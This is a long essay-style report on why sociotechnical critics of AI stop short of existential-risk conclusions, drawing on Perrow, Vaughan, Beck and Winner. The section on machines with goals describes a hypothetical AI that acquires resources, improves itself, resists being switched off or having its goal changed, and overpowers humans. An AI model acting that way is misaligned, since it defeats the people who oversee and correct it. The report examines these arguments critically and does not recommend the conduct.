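# Why sociotechnical critics of AI risk stop short of existential conclusions

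## Who the critics are and what they decline to conclude

Sociotechnical critics of artificial intelligence (AI) are scholars who look for its dangers in the arrangements around the technology: who builds it, who buys it, who has to work with it and who answers for it when it fails. A sociotechnical system is one in which people, organisations, rules and machines work, and fail, together. Many of the critics come from or draw on science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how society shapes science and technology and how they shape society.

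One example is a tool that Epic, a company that sells medical-records systems, developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who discuss the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that one of the inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The prediction therefore relied partly on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, which doesn't yet exist when a ward needs a warning. No one person is clearly at fault, since each step could look reasonable to the person taking it. An engineer let the input through, the validation used the same input and so could not expose the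 mistake, hospitals put the tool to work, and doctors had to sort the real alarms from the false ones.

Many scholars who learned from the sociologists Charles Perrow and Ulrich Beck reject the idea that AI could end humanity or cripple it for good, some with contempt. This may seem surprising, because Perrow argued that the structure of complex, tightly coupled systems sooner or later produces serious accidents, and Beck described modern societies as producing hazards that their institutions cannot contain.

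The idea became famous in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement, which Noema reprinted: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both signed it. Such warnings now often include probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's systems, puts the odds of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, Fortune (2026) reported in August, while Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance that the future goes "really, really badly". These estimates are of different things, since Amodei's could include futures in which everyone survives but is miserable.

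### Existential risk and extinction risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its academic definition in 2002, as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent tyranny. Extinction risk is narrower and includes only the risk that no humans survive.

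In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and believers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. They chose to reserve "existential" for extinction because, they argued, most of the public debate is about extinction. This definition is tidy, but it excludes the cases on which sociotechnical scholars have most to contribute.

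Whether a risk counts as existential can depend on how the term is defined. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the journalist Gil Duran on his podcast about a 2015 conversation with Elon Musk (transcript in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). She had asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk said no, because climate change would not kill every human and AI could. That reason is relevant if "existential" means extinction. It doesn't settle the question on Ord's definition, under which warming that left some survivors permanently unable to rebuild would also be an existential catastrophe.

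The same ambiguity arises with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the likely harms of AI, and they judge that such harms are "unlikely to be existential". If "existential" refers only to extinction, this is close to obvious, because a police state needs people to rule. Under Ord's definition, it is a substantial claim that a regime with such tools is unlikely to make itself permanent, and it needs an argument about how regimes end.

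"Existential" also has a looser use. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) took its title from an interview with Gebru, who said that what was really going on was "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In that headline, "existential" means something like "most serious", so it shouldn't be counted as agreement with Bostrom.

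### The story about machines with goals

The critics mostly attack what can be called the agentic account, in which an AI system pursuing its own goals is the main cause of the catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in five steps. First, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Second, some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help a system achieve whatever final goal it has. Third, a system able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, each round making the next easier, until it far surpassed its makers. Fourth, if people noticed that it was doing the wrong thing and tried to switch it off or change its goal, it would resist, because either would keep it from achieving its original goal. Fifth, because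 it would be so much better than humans at planning and persuasion, it would win the conflict.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a current version of the agentic account in New Delhi, warning that systems that overpower their creators could leave human civilisation as "collateral damage". Fortune (2026), which reported the speech in February, says he also argued that the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but that none can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief. That part of his argument is sociological, since it depends on markets and ownership. Defenders of the agentic account focus on the machine, but they often need institutions to explain why it gets built.

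People also worry about routes to extinction that don't require a machine with aims of its own. Swoboda and colleagues describe one in which AI helps a human attacker make a lethal pathogen or a chemical weapon, or in which an accident does comparable damage. Others, such as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describe smaller AI harms that add up to an irreversible collapse. A critic who refutes the agentic account has therefore ruled out only one of several routes. Gebru asked WIRED, in a quote Moskovitz (2026) reposted in September, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She added that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it to be so flimsy. This is a good objection to blaming AI systems instead of their builders, but it has no bearing on how many people those systems could harm.

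### Who belongs to the group

In this report, a sociotechnical critic is a scholar or research body that locates AI's dangers in institutions, power and deployment, and that doubts or rejects warnings of existential risk. The critics who fit this definition are a varied group.

Lucy Suchman is an anthropologist known for studying how people actually used office machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She objects to treating "AI" as one coherent thing. Jack Stilgoe, of University College London, studies how governments and citizens might steer new technologies instead of waiting for innovators to do it. Suchman and Stilgoe are the closest to STS proper. Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor come from computer science. Emily Bender is a linguist, and Alex Hanna directs research at Gebru's institute, focusing on the labour behind AI's training data. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation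 in New York, concentrates on the power of the large technology companies.

The critics disagree about a good deal, starting with how capable the technology is. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender compared language models of the GPT-4 period to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives canned answers to any question, and denied that such models could reason at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over decades, and describe a future in which it is far more advanced than it was when they wrote. But they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that slips out of human control, and they call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. The two pairs also differ on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available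 so that defenders have it too, while Hanna and Bender want policy to concentrate on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the "AI ethics" side of the debate to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and STS. In their summary, people on that side regard uncontrollable AI as "of negligible probability, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future". Bristow and colleagues also warn against taking the division into ethics and safety camps too literally, since the camps overlap and each has internal disagreements, as the list above shows.

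The critics in this group think that complex systems fail badly, that the companies in charge of AI are reckless and that regulators are weak, yet they do not conclude that AI threatens human extinction. That combination needs explaining, but many sceptics about AI extinction don't share it. The best-known is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the fear of AI takeover confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. He trusts engineers to test and correct what they build, and argues more broadly that technology has made life safer. His scepticism is unsurprising, because someone who expects systems to work reasonably well has no reason to expect AI to kill everybody. It is also unsurprising that Nick Clegg dismissed the more futuristic predictions while he was Meta's president of global affairs.

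### Four ways of stopping short

"The critics reject existential risk" covers at least four positions, and an argument that damages one of them can leave the others untouched.

Some critics deny the risk outright. "Magical machine gods don't exist," Gebru told Duran. Hanna and Bender wrote of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". Such denials depend on a view of what machines are and can do, so they can be tested against evidence about machines. Hanna and Bender's denial depends on their claim that language models understand nothing and cannot reason.

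Others say the catastrophe is possible but very unlikely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She added that she believed a superintelligent system would care about human values. Her reason concerns the machine itself and doesn't depend on any theory of institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor express the same degree of doubt about a different risk when they call the slow damage that people and companies do with AI "unlikely to be existential".

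Narayanan and Kapoor are the main defenders of a third position, which is to decline to estimate the risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability either from similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or from a physical model, as an astronomer does with asteroid impacts. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar past events and no trustworthy model, so the figures in circulation are guesses, "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They object to governments using such figures, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise.

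Declining to estimate a risk is not the same as denying it, because nobody can call a risk negligible without knowing whether its chance is closer to one in ten or one in a million. Inquiry can continue without an estimate. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also finds little empirical evidence for assessing AI catastrophe, and in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) he takes this as a reason to give policymakers other tools for handling uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to estimate is in some tension with their own use of "unlikely", which is itself a claim about probability. They could reply that a rough ranking needs less support than a percentage does. That may be true, but they would still need some support for the ranking.

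Critics who hold the fourth position refuse to give the risk priority, whatever its size. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster already face threats to their existence, and that AI systems contribute to those threats. In remarks recorded in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world is "another way of sitting on our hands while these harms play out". Whittaker could accept Hinton's odds and still make this argument. Evidence about machine capabilities cannot refute it, because it concerns whose suffering counts and when. An opponent would have to show that work on the larger danger takes nothing away from the people she names, or that the danger would harm them too.

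In practice, critics mix these positions. Hanna and Bender deny the risk and refuse to prioritize it in the same short article. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price and Connelly quote at the start of a reply, does both in a couple of sentences. It told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". The word "tomorrow's" places the danger in the future, while "actual" implies that it isn't real. A reader who agrees with the first point might not notice that they have also accepted the second.

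### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Explanations of why the critics stop short are easy to misuse, as are explanations of beliefs in general. A debunking explanation accounts for someone's belief without assuming that the belief is true. For example, a man from a family of Arsenal supporters might think that Arsenal are the best team in England. His upbringing explains his opinion equally well whether they are top of the league or bottom. If his word were the only evidence, learning about his family would be a good reason to discount it, but we still wouldn't know where Arsenal are in the table.

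If training in science and technology studies (STS) inclines scholars to dismiss talk of extinction whether or not the danger is real, their dismissal alone is weaker evidence about the danger. That would not change the strength of their arguments or make AI any more dangerous.

Critics also explain extinction warnings by the interests and professional culture of the people who issue them. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that AI insiders talk about extinction to tell investors that their work is supremely important. Gebru interprets this talk as a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does, and she connects the latest round of warnings with stock-market flotations and defence contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more mildly that people who already believe AI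 will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high estimate of the probability of doom has become a way to show commitment among those who work on AI safety.

The sales theory explains warnings from chief executives better than warnings from people who quit. In September 2026 Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as the industry's recklessness, and that Bilal Chughtai had left Google DeepMind saying that AI might kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that existential warnings had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the warnings and the boom. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation holds up better because it is aimed at forecasts that rest on little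 except the forecasters' judgement. How the forecasters came by their views therefore matters a great deal.

Explaining why someone holds a view, even correctly, doesn't refute an argument whose premises are stated. Risto Uuk, the second author on the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A hostile reader could dismiss the paper for that reason, but Uuk's employer doesn't show whether the critics' arguments are sound.

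The simplest explanation for why the critics stop short of existential conclusions is that they have examined the technology and judged it incapable of what the warnings describe, in which case there may be nothing to debunk. Another possibility is that the methods they developed by studying disasters that people survived and could investigate cannot support a claim about human extinction. A third, moral explanation is that they want to hold people responsible for what machines do, and a story about a machine with its own goals seems to excuse its makers. They may also distrust speculation about the future because they have watched promoters of one technology after another use it to raise money. Or the cause may be political, since extinction became the subject of AI safety, a rival camp that scholars of AI ethics were already competing with for money and attention.

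## How large a disaster the theories of systemic failure predict

The idea that the critics should expect the worst from AI depends on the claim that the theories they draw on predict enormous disasters. Readers can check this claim in the books that present the theories, where the authors mostly name the worst outcome they had in mind.

The four most important theorists of systemic failure all explain harm without assuming a villain or a machine with its own goals. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in power stations, chemical plants, ships and aircraft. Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, spent years studying a single decision at NASA. Ulrich Beck wrote about whole societies, and the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about the old fear that technology has slipped out of human control. A systemic catastrophe is a large disaster caused by interactions within a system rather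 than by a single faulty part or culprit.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow began studying accidents in 1979, when he agreed to write a paper on the one at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalls that until then he had explained organisations by who held power in them, but he quickly decided that this accident needed a different explanation. The work led to *Normal Accidents* (1984). Ohio University's *Book Review*, a long course summary of the book, describes the accident in close detail.

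A reactor of this type has two loops of cooling water. The primary loop carries heat away from the core. Water in the secondary loop picks up that heat, turns to steam and drives the turbine. On 28 March 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked through a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary loop's water. The leak probably set off a false signal, and the loop's pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier. A repair tag was covering the control panel light that would have shown the valves were closed.

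The reactor then shut itself down. But fuel gives off heat for days after a shutdown, and nothing was removing that heat, so pressure in the primary loop rose. A relief valve opened to relieve it and then failed to close. The valve's indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. All of these failures happened within thirteen seconds. Over the next two hours and twenty minutes, 32,000 gallons of cooling water ran out through the open valve.

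Meanwhile, pumps were forcing cold water into the core. The operators turned them down because their instruments showed that the pressuriser, a tank whose cushion of steam protects the pipes from shocks, was filling with water, and their procedures required them to prevent this. No instrument measured the water level in the core itself. Hot metal reacted with the water, releasing hydrogen, which exploded thirty-three hours into the accident. The explosion produced half the pressure that the containment building could withstand.

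The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow replied in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the operators had done what some experts had been recommending months before. After the accident the manufacturer advised the opposite, which proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the industry moved back towards the earlier advice.

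Perrow concluded that two properties of the plant had caused the accident. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody designed and nobody on the spot can understand in time. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can isolate it. A system with both properties will eventually produce an accident because of its structure, and Perrow called this a normal accident. He did not mean that such accidents are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in the 1999 edition, which the web page *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) excerpts.

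Perrow thought that adding backups, the obvious remedy, often made matters worse. Backups protect a plant only if they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several supposedly separate systems, and each new safety device adds connections through which that can happen. Better management cannot fully solve the problem either, because tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience to procedure, while complexity requires operators who are free to improvise when the procedure doesn't fit.

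### What decides the size of a normal accident

Perrow placed systems on a grid according to how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and military early-warning systems are complex and tightly coupled. Dams are simple but tightly coupled, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and most manufacturing is simple and loosely coupled.

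A system's place on this grid does not indicate how many people an accident would kill. Space missions are in the same corner as nuclear plants but usually put only their crews at risk. Dams are in a safer part of the grid, but a dam failure can drown a town. Complexity and coupling explain why a failure spreads through a system, but the size of the disaster depends on what the system contains, such as uranium, chlorine or a large body of water. Perrow therefore needed a separate measure, which he called catastrophic potential.

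Perrow judged the size of a disaster by who gets hurt, distinguishing operators, passengers and other users, bystanders, and finally fetuses and future generations. A reviewer of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* in 1985 quotes the passages in which he gave rough numbers. More than a hundred dead passengers would count as a catastrophe. Accidents at chemical plants and with toxic cargoes at sea would normally kill hundreds of bystanders. For nuclear power, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, Perrow thought in terms of thousands or millions. In his 1981 article he had described the potential of a nuclear plant as "100,000 immediate deaths, a poisoned land".

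These numbers are terrible, but they fall far short of human extinction. Even the future generations in Perrow's scheme are people who are born and suffer from radiation or toxic chemicals, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born.

The reviewer complained that Perrow said almost nothing about ordinary pollution, which isn't an accident because factories emit it when working as intended. Perrow's theory doesn't easily cover small harms that add up, the kind of harm that Kasirzadeh's account of AI risk depends on.

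Perrow's 1981 article also implies another limit on size, though he wasn't making a point about size. In September 1977 a plant in Ohio had gone through a sequence very similar to the one at Three Mile Island, in which a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the same pumps. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants, but it circulated inside the company and reached customers only after Three Mile Island. Perrow's explanation was that each plant is tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to the rest of the industry, so warnings don't spread from one plant to another. The same loose coupling also keeps accidents from spreading. Radiation from Three Mile Island could have drifted over a large part of Pennsylvania, but the breakdown itself was confined to that plant, and the seventy or so other American plants kept running while its core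 overheated.

Normal accidents that killed thousands of people are also hard to find. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. Reviewers credited Perrow with anticipating much worse events, and MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) judged that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had all confirmed his warnings. At Bhopal, in India, gas from a pesticide plant killed about 2,000 people immediately in December 1984 and perhaps 8,000 more later. But Perrow himself later denied that these were normal accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe* he reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. Chernobyl and Fukushima didn't meet that standard. Fukushima's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, though a year earlier Perrow (2011) had described Fukushima as the sort of cascading disaster that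 normal accidents bring about. He also blamed management failures for Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

By Perrow's own later account, the worst industrial disasters of the period happened mainly because people ignored warnings, and complexity and coupling only made them worse. This doesn't refute his theory, since he had argued in 1981 that the nuclear industry was too young to have shown the harm it could do. But the prediction of a catastrophe has two parts, one about why accidents are inevitable and one about how much harm the material could do, and the well-known cases don't show both at once.

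He compared each system's catastrophic potential with the cost of doing without it, though he admitted that the comparison was impressionistic. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict DNA research and some marine transport, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. According to Times Higher Education's *A web of disasters waiting to occur*, mainstream American disaster planners almost never cited the book because he concluded that human beings should not build some systems at all. His argument needs judgements that an accident will come eventually and about how bad it could be. Neither has to be a percentage, which matters for critics who think that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

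### Missiles and microbes

One would expect Perrow to come closest to predicting the end of civilisation when he discusses nuclear weapons, and he had serious false alarms to draw on. On 9 November 1979, monitors in Colorado, Honolulu and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, and a thousand American missiles went on low-level alert. The following June, the screens showed incoming missiles again. The warning system constantly sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real alarm, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers established within minutes that the alarm was false, because neither the satellites nor the radar had picked up any launches.

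Collins reports in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow thought the complexity and unreliability of nuclear weapon systems partly protect us, because too few of the parts are likely to work for an accident to become a catastrophe. This is consistent with his view that complicated machinery breaks down, which should apply to a doomsday machine too. But it is little comfort, and Perrow still wanted to get rid of the weapons.

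Others have taken Perrow's theory further in this direction. *A limit to safety* (2023), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that the absence of nuclear detonations in populated areas since 1945 doesn't show that one is unlikely in future. It also describes the rival school, high reliability theory, whose supporters think that good design and management can make even very hazardous technologies extremely safe. The false alarms don't settle which school is right. A follower of Perrow can point to the 46-cent chip that put bombers on alert, while a high reliability theorist can point to the independent sensors that exposed the error within minutes.

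Gene splicing is a more interesting case when considering scale. In the early 1970s the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned the biochemist Paul Berg, worried that an experiment might create a hybrid organism of unknown infectivity that could survive in humans. Scientists' concern led to an international conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Perrow put gene splicing in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his grid. He also wrote of "eco-system accidents", in which a human-made material enters an environment where nobody knows how it will behave or can easily trace its effects.

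The discussion of genetic engineering is the part of *Normal Accidents* that most plausibly allows for a disaster without an obvious maximum, because organisms can reproduce, whereas the harm from a tank of chlorine is limited by how much chlorine it holds. It is also the part Perrow was least sure of, which he admitted, according to Kelman's review *Beyond Body Counts*, was because people knew less about genetic engineering.

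### Concentrated targets

Perrow's next book on disasters, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), moves from single plants to a whole country. It starts from the premise that organisations will always fail to some degree, whether they face a hurricane, an industrial accident or a terrorist. The amount of harm depends on what they have gathered in one place. Perrow describes concentrations of energy (explosives, toxic chemicals and dry forest), of population, and of economic and political power. These are connected because powerful companies get rid of the rules that would have kept dangerous materials away from crowded places.

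He warned that railway cars carry ninety tons of chlorine through American cities, where a release of the gas would endanger up to seven million people, and that a meltdown could irradiate an area half the size of Pennsylvania. In the Mississippi flood of 1993, more than fifty propane tanks in South St. Louis threatened an explosion that could have killed thousands, until a levee broke south of the city and the water fell. He also worried about Microsoft, because so many computers ran Windows that they all shared the same weaknesses. This common-cause failure could spread across the country instead of being contained as Three Mile Island was, because machines that are far apart can fail together if they run the same software.

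Perrow's remedy is to "shrink the targets": store less poison in one place, keep people off flood plains, and break up large firms or replace them with networks of small ones. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objected that lower density only moves the risk to other places, other people or a later time. Perrow would presumably reply that ten small explosions in ten places are easier to survive than one enormous one. That is true of propane explosions, but less obviously true of hazards that spread.

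Early in *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow sets epidemics aside because they travel so fast that even dispersed populations are at risk, and he says much the same about biological weapons. He therefore leaves out the disasters for which target size makes no difference, including some of the most likely candidates for killing a large part of humanity. The omission is reasonable in a book about target size, but it means the book is not a survey of the worst that could happen.

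In 2012 he was working on global warming, which he called the "last catastrophe" (the quotation marks are his). The phrase may just be a play on his own title.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold. Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), reached the disturbing conclusion that managers had mostly followed the rules. She found this more troubling than the common assumption that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

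Vaughan studied the group of engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol who were responsible for the boosters. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but in 1981 a booster came back with a ring that hot gas had eroded. The engineers calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, found a margin of safety and classified the problem as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted that damage too. Each decision was defensible given the one before it, and the group took each successful flight as evidence that the analysis was sound. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that it was too cold to fly. By then the group had been recording the joint as safe in official documents for years, and the engineers couldn't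 prove otherwise to the standard NASA expected.

Perrow wasn't persuaded by Vaughan's cultural explanation. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he described how the engineers who opposed the launch pounded tables that night, only to be told to put on their managerial hats. He saw this as an exercise of power, and wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers achieves little, because their successors would inherit the same schedule, budget and habits of reasoning. The organisation and the political pressure on it would have to change. Perrow would look harder at who can overrule whom. Many of today's AI critics sound more like Perrow than Vaughan, because they focus on the power of large companies.

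The largest disaster in Vaughan's case is the death of a crew. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had grown used to insulation hitting the shuttle during launch, fits her account well and killed seven more people. People can get used to warning signs in any organisation, including one that handles something far more dangerous than a shuttle, but only after a run of near misses that turn out all right. Vaughan's account explains why people stop being alarmed, while the amount of damage that follows depends, as in Perrow's theory, on the technology they are operating.

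### Hazards that nobody can insure

Beck's *Risk Society* appeared in German in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, and in English in 1992. Beck wrote about social conflict rather than the causes of particular accidents. He argued that industrial societies had once fought mainly over the distribution of wealth, but now increasingly fought over the distribution of hazards that their own success had produced.

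An ordinary factory accident, the argument goes, happens in one place and ends, and its victims can be counted and compensated. Insurers can price such accidents from past cases, and courts can find out who caused them. By contrast, radiation, toxic chemicals and damage to the climate cross borders, people often cannot see or smell them, and some of their victims are not yet born. *Society and Technological Risks*, an encyclopedia survey of the sociology, adds that toxic injuries have no definable end, so the victims can never know that they are safe. Thousands of firms and officials contribute to such hazards within the law, so each can truthfully deny having caused the harm. Beck called this organised irresponsibility. Engineers declared nuclear power safe, but private insurers refused to cover the largest hazards, and Beck took their refusal as a kind of admission that the danger was real.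 Perrow had made a similar point in 1981, when he complained that an American law capped the liability of nuclear utilities and left taxpayers to cover the rest.

Beck mentions extinction early in the book, when he contrasts the personal risks that Columbus took with the modern threat that life on Earth might destroy itself. No other work in this group describes a worst case this severe. But he doesn't say how it would happen, and his theory doesn't depend on it. He sets out to explain why science, law and insurance can no longer manage large hazards. A hazard can be uninsurable because nobody can price it, or because all the claims would arrive at once, and neither implies that it could kill everybody. His remedies are political. He would open scientific claims to outside criticism, make the producers of a hazard prove that it is safe, and bring decisions that companies and laboratories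 now make into public debate.

### Out of control without a will

Winner differs most from the others because he didn't study disasters. *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines what people, from Mary Shelley onwards, have meant when they said that technology was out of control. He rejected the idea that machines have purposes of their own, but he thought the complaint was about something real.

Winner argued that people build technical systems to serve their ends, but the systems come to depend on one another, and society drifts because nobody foresees or chooses their combined effects. A large system also needs certain conditions to work, such as a steady supply of fuel, trained staff and reliable demand, and its operators try to secure them through advertising, lobbying and other means. Eventually they adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation.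 For example, a city that built roads to help people get around ends up arranging where people live and work to suit the roads, although nobody decided on this outcome and there may be nobody able to undo it.

The worst outcome in the book is that people lose the ability to govern their own technology, and much of their political freedom with it. Winner also discussed breakdowns, in which one missing part stops an interdependent system from working, but deaths weren't his main worry. His remedy was to take technologies apart, in some cases literally, by disconnecting them for a time to learn what people had come to depend on and whether they wanted it back. He also wanted technologies that ordinary people could understand and alter.

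A permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, even if it killed no one. Winner didn't say that the loss was permanent, and his remedy would make sense only if it could be reversed. Still, he describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any machine wanting to take it, a possibility people overlook when they think that losing control to AI requires a machine with a will.

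### The largest outcomes, side by side

| Work | What the author studied | Largest outcome named | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Normal Accidents* | Single high-risk systems | Thousands or millions of victims, including future generations | Abandon some technologies, restrict or improve others |
| Perrow, *The Next Catastrophe* | Concentrations of energy, people and power in the United States | Up to seven million people in danger from one chlorine release | Shrink the targets |
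| Vaughan, *The Challenger Launch Decision* | One group of engineers and managers | The loss of a crew | Change the organisation and the pressures on it |
| Beck, *Risk Society* | Industrial societies | The self-destruction of life on Earth, as a threat | Democratic control of science and industry |
| Winner, *Autonomous Technology* | Technology as a whole | Loss of human control over technology | Dismantle and rebuild on terms people can understand |

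The claim that the critics' own theories predict systemic catastrophe is therefore true of Perrow, as long as "catastrophe" means something like a ruined region or a very large death toll. It is true of Beck on a global scale, although he is precise only in predicting that institutions will fail to cope. Vaughan predicts that organisations will keep persuading themselves to accept risks that lead to disasters, most of them much smaller. Winner predicts a loss of control that need not kill anyone. Only Beck mentions extinction, and he doesn't explain how it would happen. A scholar could consistently accept all these theories and deny that AI will wipe out humanity, but she would find it much harder to be relaxed about AI in power grids, weapons or laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

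The people who now reject the extinction warnings mostly trained outside this tradition, in anthropology, linguistics or computer science. Beck died in 2015 and Perrow in 2019, before the present argument about AI and extinction took off. Gebru became known for measuring how much worse commercial face-analysis software performed on darker-skinned women, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known criticisms concern predictions that don't work. Stilgoe is closer to Beck and Winner in his interest in who steers a technology.

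Like the older authors, most of the critics look past the machine to the organisation, distrust official assurances, and ask who bears the risk. Some of their conclusions match as well. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be spread widely instead of left with a few companies, which resembles Perrow's advice about concentration, although Perrow also thought some technologies were too dangerous for anyone to have. Sharing this outlook doesn't commit anyone to a prediction about the size of the worst disaster. The charge that the critics ignore their own theory applies only to the few who use Perrow or Beck, and even they would be ignoring a theory about large disasters, not extinction.

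People who warn of extinction from AI also draw on these theories. The Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on extinction, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues there, has a section on organisational risks that begins with the Challenger disaster.

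## The reasons critics give about AI itself

The theories of Perrow, Vaughan, Beck and Winner don't establish how large an AI disaster could be, so a critic who calls extinction by AI fanciful needs reasons specific to AI. Several critics have given such reasons, and if those reasons are good, it isn't very puzzling that these critics stop short of existential conclusions.

The reasons concern what language models can do, how quickly organisations put them in charge of anything important, and how many chances people would have to stop a disaster. Critics gave most of these reasons between 2021 and 2025. The technology has changed a great deal since then, so some can now be checked.

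### Text predictors

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the capability argument its best-known form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, though extinction wasn't their subject. They objected to the race to build ever larger language models because these models used a lot of energy, absorbed the prejudices of the internet and drew researchers into beating one benchmark after another. They had models of the GPT-3 generation in mind.

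Bender and colleagues based their argument on how language models are trained. Training adjusts a model until it is good at predicting a piece of text from the text around it. Language pairs forms, such as marks on a page, with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms. The model can learn which forms tend to go together, they argued, but it has no access to what anyone means by them. As evidence, they cited experiments in which models had done well on tests of understanding by picking up accidental cues. Researchers showed this by removing the cues. Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, and called it a stochastic parrot.

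They also explained why people are so easily impressed. Readers make sense of a text by imagining what its author was trying to say, even when there is no author. Bender (2026), in the Oxford encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, as a therapist might. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private.

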